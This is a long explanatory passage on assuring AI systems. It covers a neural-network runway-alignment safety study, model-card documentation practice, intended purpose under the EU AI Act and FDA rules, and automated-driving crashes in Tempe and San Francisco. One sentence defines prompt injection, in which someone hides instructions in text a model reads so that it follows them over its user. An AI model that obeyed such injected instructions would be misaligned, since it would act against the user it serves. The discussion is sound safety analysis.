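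The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter is meant to reject images unlike the training data. For each image that passes, the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its angle to the runway. The flight management system compares the three pairs of estimates, determines a correction and sends it to the autopilot. The team considers one version in which a human can override the autopilot and another with no human.

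The team used an existing published network and a public set of images from a flight simulator. The images show one runway, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. Before an image reaches the network, software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels and adjusts it so that every image has the same average brightness. The network has only 162 neurons, including its two outputs, because its creators wanted to analyse it mathematically.

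The real system would have to work with cameras on the nose and both wings, but the images come only from the right wing. The runway looks different from the other two positions, so the test results do not apply to them.

### Hazards and requirements

The team considered two ways each part of the system can fail, either by stopping or by continuing to run and giving wrong answers. The resulting failure conditions form a chain from the network up to the aircraft.

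| Level | Stops working | Gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering | Incorrect steering |
| Three perception subsystems together | No correction data | Dangerously misleading correction data |
| Neural network | The filter rejects unfamiliar images, so the network produces nothing | The network misjudges a slightly distorted image |

The team rated all six as catastrophic, and notes that they are examples and not a complete list.

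The right-hand column is harder to define for a neural network. When a pressure gauge gives a wrong reading, something has usually broken, but a network can misjudge an ordinary image while working exactly as its developers expect, because they don't expect it to be right every time. Paul and colleagues therefore count any behaviour of the network as a failure if it can contribute to a failure higher up, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. This is sensible because it stops a developer from dismissing a dangerous error as normal for machine learning.

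They then wrote four requirements.

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perception subsystem | Compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line during approach and landing |
| Neural network | Compute the same angle when it receives an image that has passed the filter |
| Training data | Include all known variations, apart from deliberate attacks, that can affect the output in foreseeable operating conditions |
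| Flight management system | Announce a failure when all three sets of corrections disagree for ten consecutive cycles |

These requirements are illustrations, but as written they would fail Intent. The system needs both the angle and the sideways distance, and no requirement mentions the distance. An aircraft could be parallel to the centre line but ten metres to one side of it. The first two requirements also cover the approach, when the aircraft is still in the air, although the training images show it moving along the runway. Neither gives a permitted error, so a network that was 20 degrees out would still satisfy the requirement to compute an angle.

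A careful reviewer of an Intent argument should catch all three problems, because they have to compare the written requirements with the system's purpose. A checklist item requiring "a permitted error for every output" would reveal two of them more quickly, because anyone filling it in would have to list the outputs.

### The three arguments

Paul and colleagues write one argument for each property and apply these arguments only to the component that contains the filter and the network. They expect engineers to assure the conventional parts under existing standards or with separate arguments. Holloway accepts this kind of mixture in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (2022).

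For the Intent argument to hold, the component's requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. Premises about the training data take the place of a detailed specification. The developer must show that the training images suit the foreseeable operating conditions and that none are incorrect or malicious. The component must also not operate outside the scope its stakeholders wanted, so it has a filter.

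The Correctness argument covers how the developer trained the network and whether the finished component meets its requirements. The developer must test the network again after installing it on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. As in AMLAS, the final tests must use data kept out of development, so that nobody can tune the network to pass them.

Both arguments depend on the camera software preparing every image the same way during training, testing and flight. If an update cropped the images slightly differently, the earlier test results might no longer apply. The team assumes other engineers will check that the preparation stays the same as part of their work on the camera system.

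Innocuity was the hardest to argue. In a conventional program, an engineer can often find a function that no requirement calls for and then remove it or show that it is harmless. Nobody can reliably do this with a neural network, whose parts do not correspond to separate requirements. Paul and colleagues replace the search for unneeded parts with two premises:

1. The safety assessment identifies every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect.
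2. Requirements, either on the component or on the system that receives its output, deal with each of these.

If both premises are true, and engineers have met the requirements, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect, whether or not anyone knows what that part does. This reasoning is valid, but it replaces the difficulty of looking inside the network with the difficulty of completing a list of hazards. Its soundness depends on the first premise, and Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove that an assessment has found every failure condition of a system operating in the real world.

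Writing the argument improved the hypothetical design. With one camera, an ordinary-looking image could produce a wrong estimate, and nothing inside the perception subsystem could detect the error. The second premise originally allowed only requirements on the component itself, so it could not cover this case. The team widened the premise to include the receiving system and used three perception subsystems, so that the flight management system could compare their estimates. A standard design rule against relying on a single sensor for a critical function would have led to much the same change.

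The team also encoded the hazards and requirements in a formal language, so that software could later help assemble the assurance case. Daw and Holloway advise against automating this work while people are still deciding what a good argument for a new technology looks like. They think engineers and regulators need to work through the reasoning by hand first.

### An average that hides the night

The network's creators trained five versions, four on images from a single kind of light each and the fifth on all 179,327 images. Paul and colleagues report each version's loss on test images from each kind of light. The loss combines the squared errors in distance and angle, so lower is better.

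| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.32 | 4.74 | 2.94 | 103.40 |
| Afternoon | 3.91 | 3.27 | 3.27 | 68.90 |
| Overcast | 2.62 | 3.88 | 1.17 | 78.47 |
| Night | 69.61 | 71.08 | 58.09 | 21.59 |
| All four | 3.23 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 15.74 |

The afternoon version does well in daylight, but its loss at night is about 21 times its loss in the afternoon. A developer who tested it only in daylight would not have found this.

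The version trained on everything is clearly the best choice overall, and it is the one the team uses in its study. Its simple mean across the four conditions is

(3.23 + 3.73 + 2.73 + 15.74) ÷ 4 ≈ 6.4

The three daytime losses average 3.2 and the night loss is almost five times that, so the mean of 6.4 is not close to the loss in any single condition. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 7 for the mean, the network would pass, although its loss at night is more than twice the limit. The mean also depends on how many night images are in the test. They make up a quarter of this one, but if they made up one in twenty, the mean would be about 3.9 and the problem would be almost invisible. The invented fracture tool passed its test in the same way, because few of the X-rays were of children.

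Even the night figure is an average. If the loss is the squared error in metres plus the squared error in degrees, 15.74 could mean a typical error of about 4 metres in position with no error in angle, or about 4 degrees in angle with no error in position. These errors need different corrections but produce the same figure. Averaging can also hide a rare, very large error. A single position estimate that was off by 40 metres would add only about 0.24 to the average over the 6,652 night images.

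The night results also show a weakness in the third requirement, on training data. The network was trained on 45,118 night images, slightly more than for any other condition, but was still much worse at night. A developer can therefore include a known condition in the training data, as required, without making the network good at handling it. Like a checklist item, the requirement specifies something the developer must do. To protect the aircraft, another requirement would have to limit the error in each condition.

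Paul and colleagues use the losses to describe the network, not as evidence for any of the three arguments. They set no maximum loss and do not work out how large an error would take the aircraft off the runway. A real safety case would need to link the loss to leaving the runway, because otherwise nobody can say whether a loss of 3.23 or 15.74 is safe.

### When the filter rejects an image or the cameras disagree

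The input filter is the first protection against unfamiliar conditions. If a technician recalibrates a camera and its images change, the filter should detect the change and keep the images from the network. This prevents a bad estimate but leaves the subsystem with no estimate. If all three subsystems lose their estimates this way, the flight management system has no correction data, which the team also rates as catastrophic. The filter may still be worthwhile, because a system that detects the loss of data can switch to an alternative if one exists.

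The filter has no detailed design yet. Paul and colleagues list as an open question how to define an abnormal image well enough to design one. Because the filter guards against images unlike the training data, even a perfect one would not help with the poor results at night. The training data contained plenty of night images, so the filter should let them through.

Comparing the networks' estimates from three cameras can catch some of those errors. If dirt on the left camera causes an error in one estimate, the other two should still match. But darkness affects all three cameras at once, and networks trained on similar images may make similar mistakes. If all three networks place the centre line two metres too far to the left, their estimates match and the flight management system has no discrepancy to announce.

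The ten-cycle rule doesn't define how far apart two estimates must be to count as disagreeing. It also requires ten consecutive cycles, so estimates that disagreed for nine cycles, agreed for one and then disagreed for another nine would not trigger an announcement. Paul and colleagues do not give the length of a cycle, which affects how far an aircraft would travel before an announcement. An aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second would cover 25 metres in ten cycles at 20 cycles a second. It would cover 500 metres at one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded its images.

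The rule requires the flight management system to announce a failure, but no requirement covers what happens next. In the version with a human pilot, the pilot could take over the steering if they were alert and enough runway remained. The version without a pilot would need another way to steer, perhaps using a radio signal from the runway, and engineers would have to show that it worked when the cameras failed. The aircraft would need this even to stop at once, since it has to stay on the runway while it brakes.

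Paul and colleagues say that they chose three cameras as a simple example and that other solutions exist. For a real aircraft, this part of the argument would need the most evidence, because the case for Innocuity relies on the flight management system to handle errors that the network cannot detect.

### How far the evidence goes

All the images come from a simulator and a single runway, so they can't show how the network would perform with worn paint, standing water or the lights of another airport. There are also too few of them. Even if all 26,396 test images were independent and the network had made no dangerous error on any of them, the 3/*n* rule would show only that it makes such errors on fewer than about one image in 8,800, and a single landing could involve dozens of images. Many of the images are probably too similar to count as independent, because the simulator recorded one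 every second as the aircraft moved.

Paul and colleagues write that several questions remain before anyone can "rigorously validate the effectiveness of the arguments", and they do not claim to have shown that the system is safe. One open question is how to estimate a network's probability of failure, as engineers do for ordinary sensors. Without that estimate, an engineer can't show that the system meets the failure rate required of a level A function in aviation. Another is how to test whether a data set represents complex operating conditions. Until there is such a test, the premises about training and test data rest largely on judgement. The study is not FAA policy, and its findings do not necessarily represent the agency's views.

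Regulators are starting with less critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will not at first accept machine learning in components at levels A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation. Their August 2025 draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) is limited to level C and below, and to networks that stop learning before they enter service. The target publication date for the standard is 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG 114* page.

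The FAA has gone furthest with an application at level D. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. The company described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the FAA's usual way of settling a question that its rules do not cover. The agreement gave Collins something close to a checklist for its own product.

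## Intended use and exclusions in product law and model documentation, 2019 to 2026

Collins could precisely describe its altitude tool because it had built the network for one job. Many AI developers instead release models for anyone to download, and people then use them in ways the developers never planned or tested.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that whoever releases a model should attach a model card. This one- to two-page document describes what the model is for and how well it works. Its section on intended use covers the main uses, the main users and out-of-scope uses. One sample exclusion is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Another excludes colour images and recommends a different model for them. Mitchell and colleagues took the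 idea from the warning labels on food and toys.

The card also gives test results, broken down by the groups and conditions that matter for the intended use. A card for the invented fracture tool would show the 70% detection rate for children on the same page as the claim that the tool "finds wrist fractures in X-rays", so a reader would easily notice the mismatch. But the proposal does not call for an argument that the results are good enough for the intended use, so a model card can contain a claim and evidence without the reasoning that connects them.

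### How developers fill in the cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large count of model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for about 90% of all downloads. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of the cards but the limitations section in only 17.4%. Even among the 100 cards of the most downloaded models, only 39% had a limitations section. Of the sections on uses, 58.2% described what the model does and 8.1% covered misuse or out-of-scope uses. The study used software to search for keywords and topics, so it may have missed some exclusions in other parts of a card.

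Later researchers used smaller or different samples. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, rated 100 Hugging Face cards. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, chose 48 popular English-language cards of at least 1,000 words, with no more than one from any organisation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a keyword check of 18 popular cards. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to turn the public information about 97,940 models into "bills of materials", machine-readable inventories similar to ingredient lists.

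| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | Limitations section filled in | 17.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Any mention of out-of-scope use | About 60% |
| Toma and colleagues | 48 long, popular cards | Out-of-scope uses filled in | 60.4% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | A section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 66.7% |
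| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 generated files | Technical limitations recorded | 16.7% |

These figures can't show whether developers improved between 2022 and 2026, because the samples and the questions differ. They suggest that exclusions are much more common on long, popular cards, though about four in ten of those cards still have none. Developers seem to find it easier to describe what a model is for than where it fails. All 48 cards that Toma and colleagues chose stated an intended use, but 14 did not name the intended users and 44 gave no results for combinations of groups, such as older women.

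A field can also be filled in without containing anything useful. Of the files that Erfan and colleagues generated, 99.99% had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.22%) had one that went beyond placeholder text. A checklist item requiring only that a description be present would have passed almost every model. A checklist could also wrongly fail models that do provide the information. The field for intended use was empty in every file, but other researchers found plenty of intended-use statements on the cards, so the software probably failed to pick them up.

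Exclusions vary in how much they rule out. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) gives examples of model cards that rule out safety-critical systems, and quotes another exclusion from the card of Falcon-180B, a large language model: "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". Enforcing the Falcon exclusion requires deciding what counts as an adequate assessment, whereas a program can enforce a minimum of 100 tokens by counting them. Readers may also have trouble finding exclusions, since Mamirov and colleagues found information about usage under 97 different headings.

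Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They added the cards in two batches and compared downloads with those of similar models whose cards they had not changed. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in one batch, with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the other 26 rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in their comparison group. The Thanksgiving holiday may explain the smaller rise. Even the 29% rise only suggests that people prefer documented models. Researchers would have to count out-of-scope uses before and after adding the cards to learn whether people respect the limits stated on them.

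Toma and colleagues had a language model write new cards for their 48 models from research papers and other files. It left the out-of-scope field empty on 16 cards, compared with 19 of the originals. Other language models checked the new cards and found no factual errors in 26 of them. Generated cards could help with the millions of models that have poor cards or none. But an exclusion is partly the developer's decision about what to support, and inferring one from a paper with software doesn't make that decision.

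### Purpose and misuse in the EU AI Act

A model card is usually voluntary, but under the EU's AI Act of 2024 a company's statement of purpose has legal consequences. In the Act, the provider is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. Apart from outright bans, the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The fracture tool would probably be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

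Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions for use, advertisements, sales statements and technical documents. The provider therefore can't set the purpose through the instructions alone. If the fracture tool's manual restricted it to adults but the brochure showed a doctor examining a child, the company would have trouble arguing that children were outside the purpose.

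The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse does not require bad intent. For example, a tired doctor who uploads a child's X-ray to the adult tool is misusing it in this sense.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so it must account for the tired doctor. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, then add controls for those that remain. It should also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the fracture tool, this order favours software that checks the patient's age over a warning in the manual. Tests must use acceptance criteria, in the form of measures and thresholds that the provider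 has set in advance and that are appropriate to the intended purpose.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on sale. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the intended purpose, the version, the test results and the accuracy for particular groups of people. The provider must also explain why its performance measures are appropriate, which requires a short argument. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give deployers the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions.

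Together, these articles link the purpose to the risks, the tests and the instructions, much as an assurance argument would, but they do not require the provider to set out the full reasoning in one place. A provider could therefore produce every required document and still leave the assessor to work out whether the tests support the stated purpose.

### How a statement of purpose moves the duties

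Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant, and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, but not writing assistance. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The employer would then have to manage the risks, write the documentation and have the system assessed. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, warns deployers that they also take over these duties if they put their own brand on a high-risk system or substantially modify it.

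The original company normally has to help the new provider, for instance by handing over information. But under Article 25, it does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion protects the company even if it does nothing to stop employers from doing so. The employer may then have a provider's duties without the technical information needed to carry them out.

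The purpose of a product's AI component can also determine whether the component counts as high-risk. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states in its introduction that a system has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and that systems intended solely for convenience or efficiency do not have one. For example, a camera system that controls lift doors has a safety function if the provider offers it to keep the doors from closing on people. The same camera and software would have no safety function under this definition if the provider offered them only to shorten waiting times.

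This gives providers a reason to describe their systems modestly. One defence is the broad definition of intended purpose, because marketing departments will often want to make strong claims about safety. Another is that a provider who considers a system harmless, even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list, must document that assessment and show it to the authorities on request. Both defences depend on someone comparing the company's documents with how it sells the product and how customers use it.

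Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those for listed uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Bans on eight practices, including social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and most of the Act's other rules since 2 August 2026. Machinery makers will follow separate but equivalent requirements, which the Commission must write into machinery law and which should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

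### Harmonised standards and the case for a list

The Act requires "appropriate" thresholds but gives no numbers. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in harmonised standards, written at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published the reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it satisfies the law. Aircraft makers are in a similar position with DO-178C.

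According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's harmonised standards. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It covers how a company organises its work, so meeting it doesn't show whether a particular CV sorter is accurate enough to use in decisions that affect people's careers.

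In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) think that ticking off long lists of requirements is not enough for AI, because engineers can't trace requirements through a neural network as they can through ordinary software. (Homologation is the official approval of a product.) A company could follow every listed practice and still not know whether the network was good enough for its task.

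One proposal is for the provider to give the assessor an assurance argument with measurable claims, and to monitor those claims after the sale. Monitoring can show that a claim no longer holds, which a certificate on file cannot. For example, a system for detecting people would count how often it misses someone in successive images. If the count exceeds a limit, such as five misses in a row, the provider has to treat the argument as no longer valid and investigate.

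A related proposal from the research project ExamAI would give companies more guidance on what to argue. As Adler and Kläs describe it in their KAN article, the developer would present two independent arguments. The first would show that the developer had chosen the most effective combination of safety measures and reduced the risk as far as practicable. The second would show with numbers that the remaining risk was low enough. The second argument is meant to catch products that are still dangerous after a company has done its best.

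EU lawmakers defend standards mainly on practical grounds. In the introduction to the amending law, they say that standards reduce legal uncertainty, duplicated testing and costs, especially for small companies, and that the lack of standards has made compliance harder than expected. They also want to prevent national authorities from interpreting the rules differently. Equal treatment matters here, because a product that passes in Helsinki should not fail in Lisbon on the same evidence. Assessment based on free-form arguments would make such inconsistent results more likely, as the McMaster group feared.

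The critics are more convincing about what a checklist can prove, but they have not shown that assessors can judge arguments consistently. Locherer and colleagues analyse the regulations but do not test their method on real assessors. Judging an argument also takes longer than checking a list, and they cite a warning that there may be too few notified bodies, the independent organisations that countries authorise to assess products. The benefits the lawmakers describe are real, but in December 2026 most of them depend on unpublished standards. For a familiar use, a good standard could prescribe which groups to test and what results to report, so that the provider would only have to argue about what is unusual in its system.

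### Intended use in American medical-device law

For decades, the United States has tied the approval of medical devices to their purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which specify the condition and patients it is for. As in the EU, the maker's advertising can count as evidence of the device's intended use.

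In the United States, most medical devices reach the market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. A maker that wants a new intended use can't take this route and usually has to provide more evidence. The intended use therefore determines which older product a new one has to match, as well as what the maker may advertise.

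In 2018 the FDA authorised Imagen's OsteoDetect, a tool for finding wrist fractures in X-rays. Its indications covered only fractures of the distal radius, the end of the larger forearm bone, in front and side views of adult wrists. The software was to assist clinicians, not replace their own review of the image. Imagen supplied a test of the software on 1,000 images and a separate study in which 24 clinicians read 200 cases, so the FDA had evidence about both the software and the people using it.

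The indications limit what the company may promote, but American doctors may generally use a legally marketed device for other purposes if they judge it right for the patient. The company would usually need a new authorisation to add children to the indications, although the FDA can approve some kinds of change in advance.

A hospital that wants to know whether a device suits its patients can look up the public summary of the FDA's decision. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the records of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. For 81.6% of them, the public documents did not give the ages of study participants, and only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity. An earlier review of 130 devices, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021), found that the records of only 17 mentioned any comparison of performance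 between demographic groups.

Companies may have sent the FDA details that the public summaries leave out, so these figures do not show that the devices went untested on particular groups. But an outsider can check little from the summaries. For example, a hospital with many patients over 80 could read that a device was for adults without finding out whether the maker had tested it on anyone that old.

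### Checklists that demand evidence

Some newer checklists try to close this gap by asking for evidence. The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) consists of yes-or-no questions, but a "Reporter" must also explain each answer and link to a supporting document. A "Reviewer" then assesses the evidence, records any limitations and decides whether the product meets the criterion, with "partial" as a possible answer. The form also records which versions of the software and model the review covers.

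The question in one sample entry is whether the team will compare patients' outcomes across social groups. The Reporter writes that emergency admissions fell overall, but that Black patients had more than the majority group at the same risk threshold. An ordinary checklist could record a "yes" because the team has made the comparison. The Reviewer marks the item "partial" and asks which threshold the team chose and why. This challenge is a defeater, although the entry doesn't use that term, and the checklist format did not prevent the Reviewer from raising it.

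The sample is an illustration, so it is not evidence that real reviewers are this alert. The Reviewer may work for the organisation that built or bought the tool, though the Coalition for Health AI recommends an independent review as well. The coalition chose the questions by surveying its members and discussing the results, which is a sensible way to collect experience but does not show that hospitals using the checklist harm fewer patients. The coalition did not expect every practice on the list to be feasible yet.

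Singapore's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* covers 11 principles, including safety, fairness and transparency. Each item names a desired outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that the company has carried out the process. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. One item requires the company to inform end users of the system's purpose and intended use, and a model card is acceptable evidence. A card that lists no exclusions would be enough for that item, although a separate item calls for limitations where applicable.

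Much of this evidence is indirect, because it concerns whether the company communicated or documented something. Some items in *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* go further. One covers how the company will make sure its assumptions still hold after it retrains a model on new data, and suggests comparing the statistical distribution of the inputs and outputs between training runs. If the fracture tool's training images had gone from 5% children to 30%, this comparison could reveal the change, but somebody would still have to decide what it meant for the claim about adults.

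### What an untested exclusion achieves

An exclusion that nobody enforces is still useful to a careful reader. *Building Trust* (2024) suggests adding a "scope" statement to model cards, in which the producer lists known problems it will not fix. The sample statement reads: "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." (In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's.) A company that reads the statement before building a customer service tool knows it has to add its own protection. The producer also benefits because it can reject reports of a problem it has already disclosed.

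But the statement doesn't make the model any less vulnerable, and a customer who talks to the finished tool will probably never see the model card. An exclusion can move responsibility from the producer to the company that builds on its model without making anybody safer. The same is true when an employer uses a writing assistant to sort CVs.

Developers can test an exclusion much as they test any other claim. If the fracture tool rejected all 300 images in a varied sample of children's X-rays, the 3/*n* rule would support a claim that it reads fewer than 1% of such images. An exclusion that depends on people needs a different test, such as observing how often doctors in a busy emergency department upload images of excluded patients. Developers who can't run either test should assume some excluded use will happen and include it in the risk assessment, as Article 9 requires for foreseeable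 misuse.

The EU has recently written this principle into one of its bans. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and, according to the European Union, also covers other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. A line in the terms of use would not be enough, because the safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must also correct misuse it observes or hears about, as far as is reasonable for the way it released the system. That will be much harder for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded than for one that runs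 on the provider's website.

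## Automated driving at the edge of its operating conditions, 2018 to 2026

The maker of an X-ray tool can tell doctors not to use it on children and rely on them to follow that instruction. A driverless car has to detect, without human help, when the road or weather is outside its operating conditions, and then do something safe. Its developer therefore needs evidence about how the car behaves when it leaves those conditions, as well as how it drives within them.

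### Writing down where a car can drive

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineers' association SAE International. Its definition of an operational design domain (ODD) includes limits on place, weather and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

J3016 also ranks automation by level. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4 the car must handle its own failures and the limits of its ODD without help. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a competent person could. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulatory Text* counts cars at all three levels as autonomous vehicles.

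ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives developers a common way to describe an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which are mainly other road users. Here are some invented entries for a car that drives itself on motorways.

| Category | Entry in the ODD | How the car could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorways with a hard shoulder; no roadworks | Compare its position with a stored map; look for cones and temporary signs |
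| Environmental conditions | Visibility of at least 150 metres; no ice | Measure how far away its sensors first pick out lane markings; monitor temperature and wheel slip |
| Dynamic elements | Motor traffic travelling in one direction; no pedestrians | Look for anything else with radar, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and cameras |

The map check is the easiest because the car can look ahead and leave the motorway before the hard shoulder ends. It can measure fog only once the fog has begun. The car can't find out that somebody is on the carriageway until they are already there, and it still has to avoid hitting them. The developer therefore still has to test how the car responds to pedestrians, despite the entry about them.

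The description must also specify how to treat conditions it doesn't list. If it doesn't mention hail, one engineer may assume that the car can drive in hail and another that it can't.

### Fog closes in on a motorway

Suppose this car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is

30 × 0.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 105 metres

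The limit of 150 metres leaves a margin of 45 metres, but the car's estimate of visibility may be up to 20% too high. When the car estimates 150 metres, the true figure may be only 125. If visibility then falls by 3 metres per second in the fog and the driver has ten seconds to take over, visibility will be down to 95 metres at the end of those ten seconds. The car can then no longer stop within the distance it can see.

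The developer should therefore have the car react at a reading of 180 metres, when true visibility is at least 150 metres. After ten seconds, visibility is still at least 120 metres. If the driver hasn't responded, the car can brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Five seconds later it has slowed to 20 metres per second and could stop in 50 metres, with visibility at 105 metres.

J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The new UN rules on automated driving use "mitigated risk condition", which is a better name because a stopped car can be in considerable danger. The software company AUTOCRYPT says in *The UN GTR for ADS* that these rules require the car to reach such a state by itself if the person who should take over doesn't respond.

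If the car stops in its lane and visibility falls to 60 metres, a human driver behind it may not see it in time. At 25 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, that driver needs about 90 metres to stop. The hard shoulder is safer, but to reach it the car must drive for a while in fog that its operational design domain (ODD) excludes. Tests in clear weather provide no evidence that it can do this. The developer has to test the fallback response outside the ODD, because that is where the car will use it.

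### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). One finding, quoted in WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), was that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

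Fortune (2019) reported that the car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 mph, a car covers 100 metres in that time and can stop in less than half that distance. But the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and didn't predict where she was going. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which at 40 mph left about 21 metres, too little to stop. Even then, according to Rappler, the software suppressed extreme braking and steering. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms, the same problem that SMIRK's developers called ghost braking.

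Uber's account of the operating conditions left out the ordinary fact that people cross roads wherever it suits them. This omission was not an exclusion, because excluding such people would have meant keeping the car off any road where they might appear, including most city streets. One of the example requirements in AMLAS, the York method for machine learning, has a similar limit. It covers only pedestrians near a crossing, so a model could fully satisfy it and still be dangerous on the road in Tempe.

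The fallback response was also inadequate. It relied on a test driver to take over, but the driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

In a letter about the crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing such systems on public roads, and that it evaluate the assessments. They are still voluntary. The law firm Covington reports in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that NHTSA doesn't approve or comment on them, and that most are high-level descriptions.

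### San Francisco, October 2023 and December 2025

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the robotaxi's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the vehicle began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her.

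Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* gives the main findings. The car reached 7.7 mph. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but an error in its estimated position kept it from recognising this. A camera on its left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her.

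In this case the fallback response was wrong. Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense because it clears the lane, but this reasoning assumes that nobody is under the car. A reviewer could have turned that assumption into a defeater by asking where a person might be after the car hits them. One way to address the defeater would be for the car to stay still after a collision unless it has good evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear.

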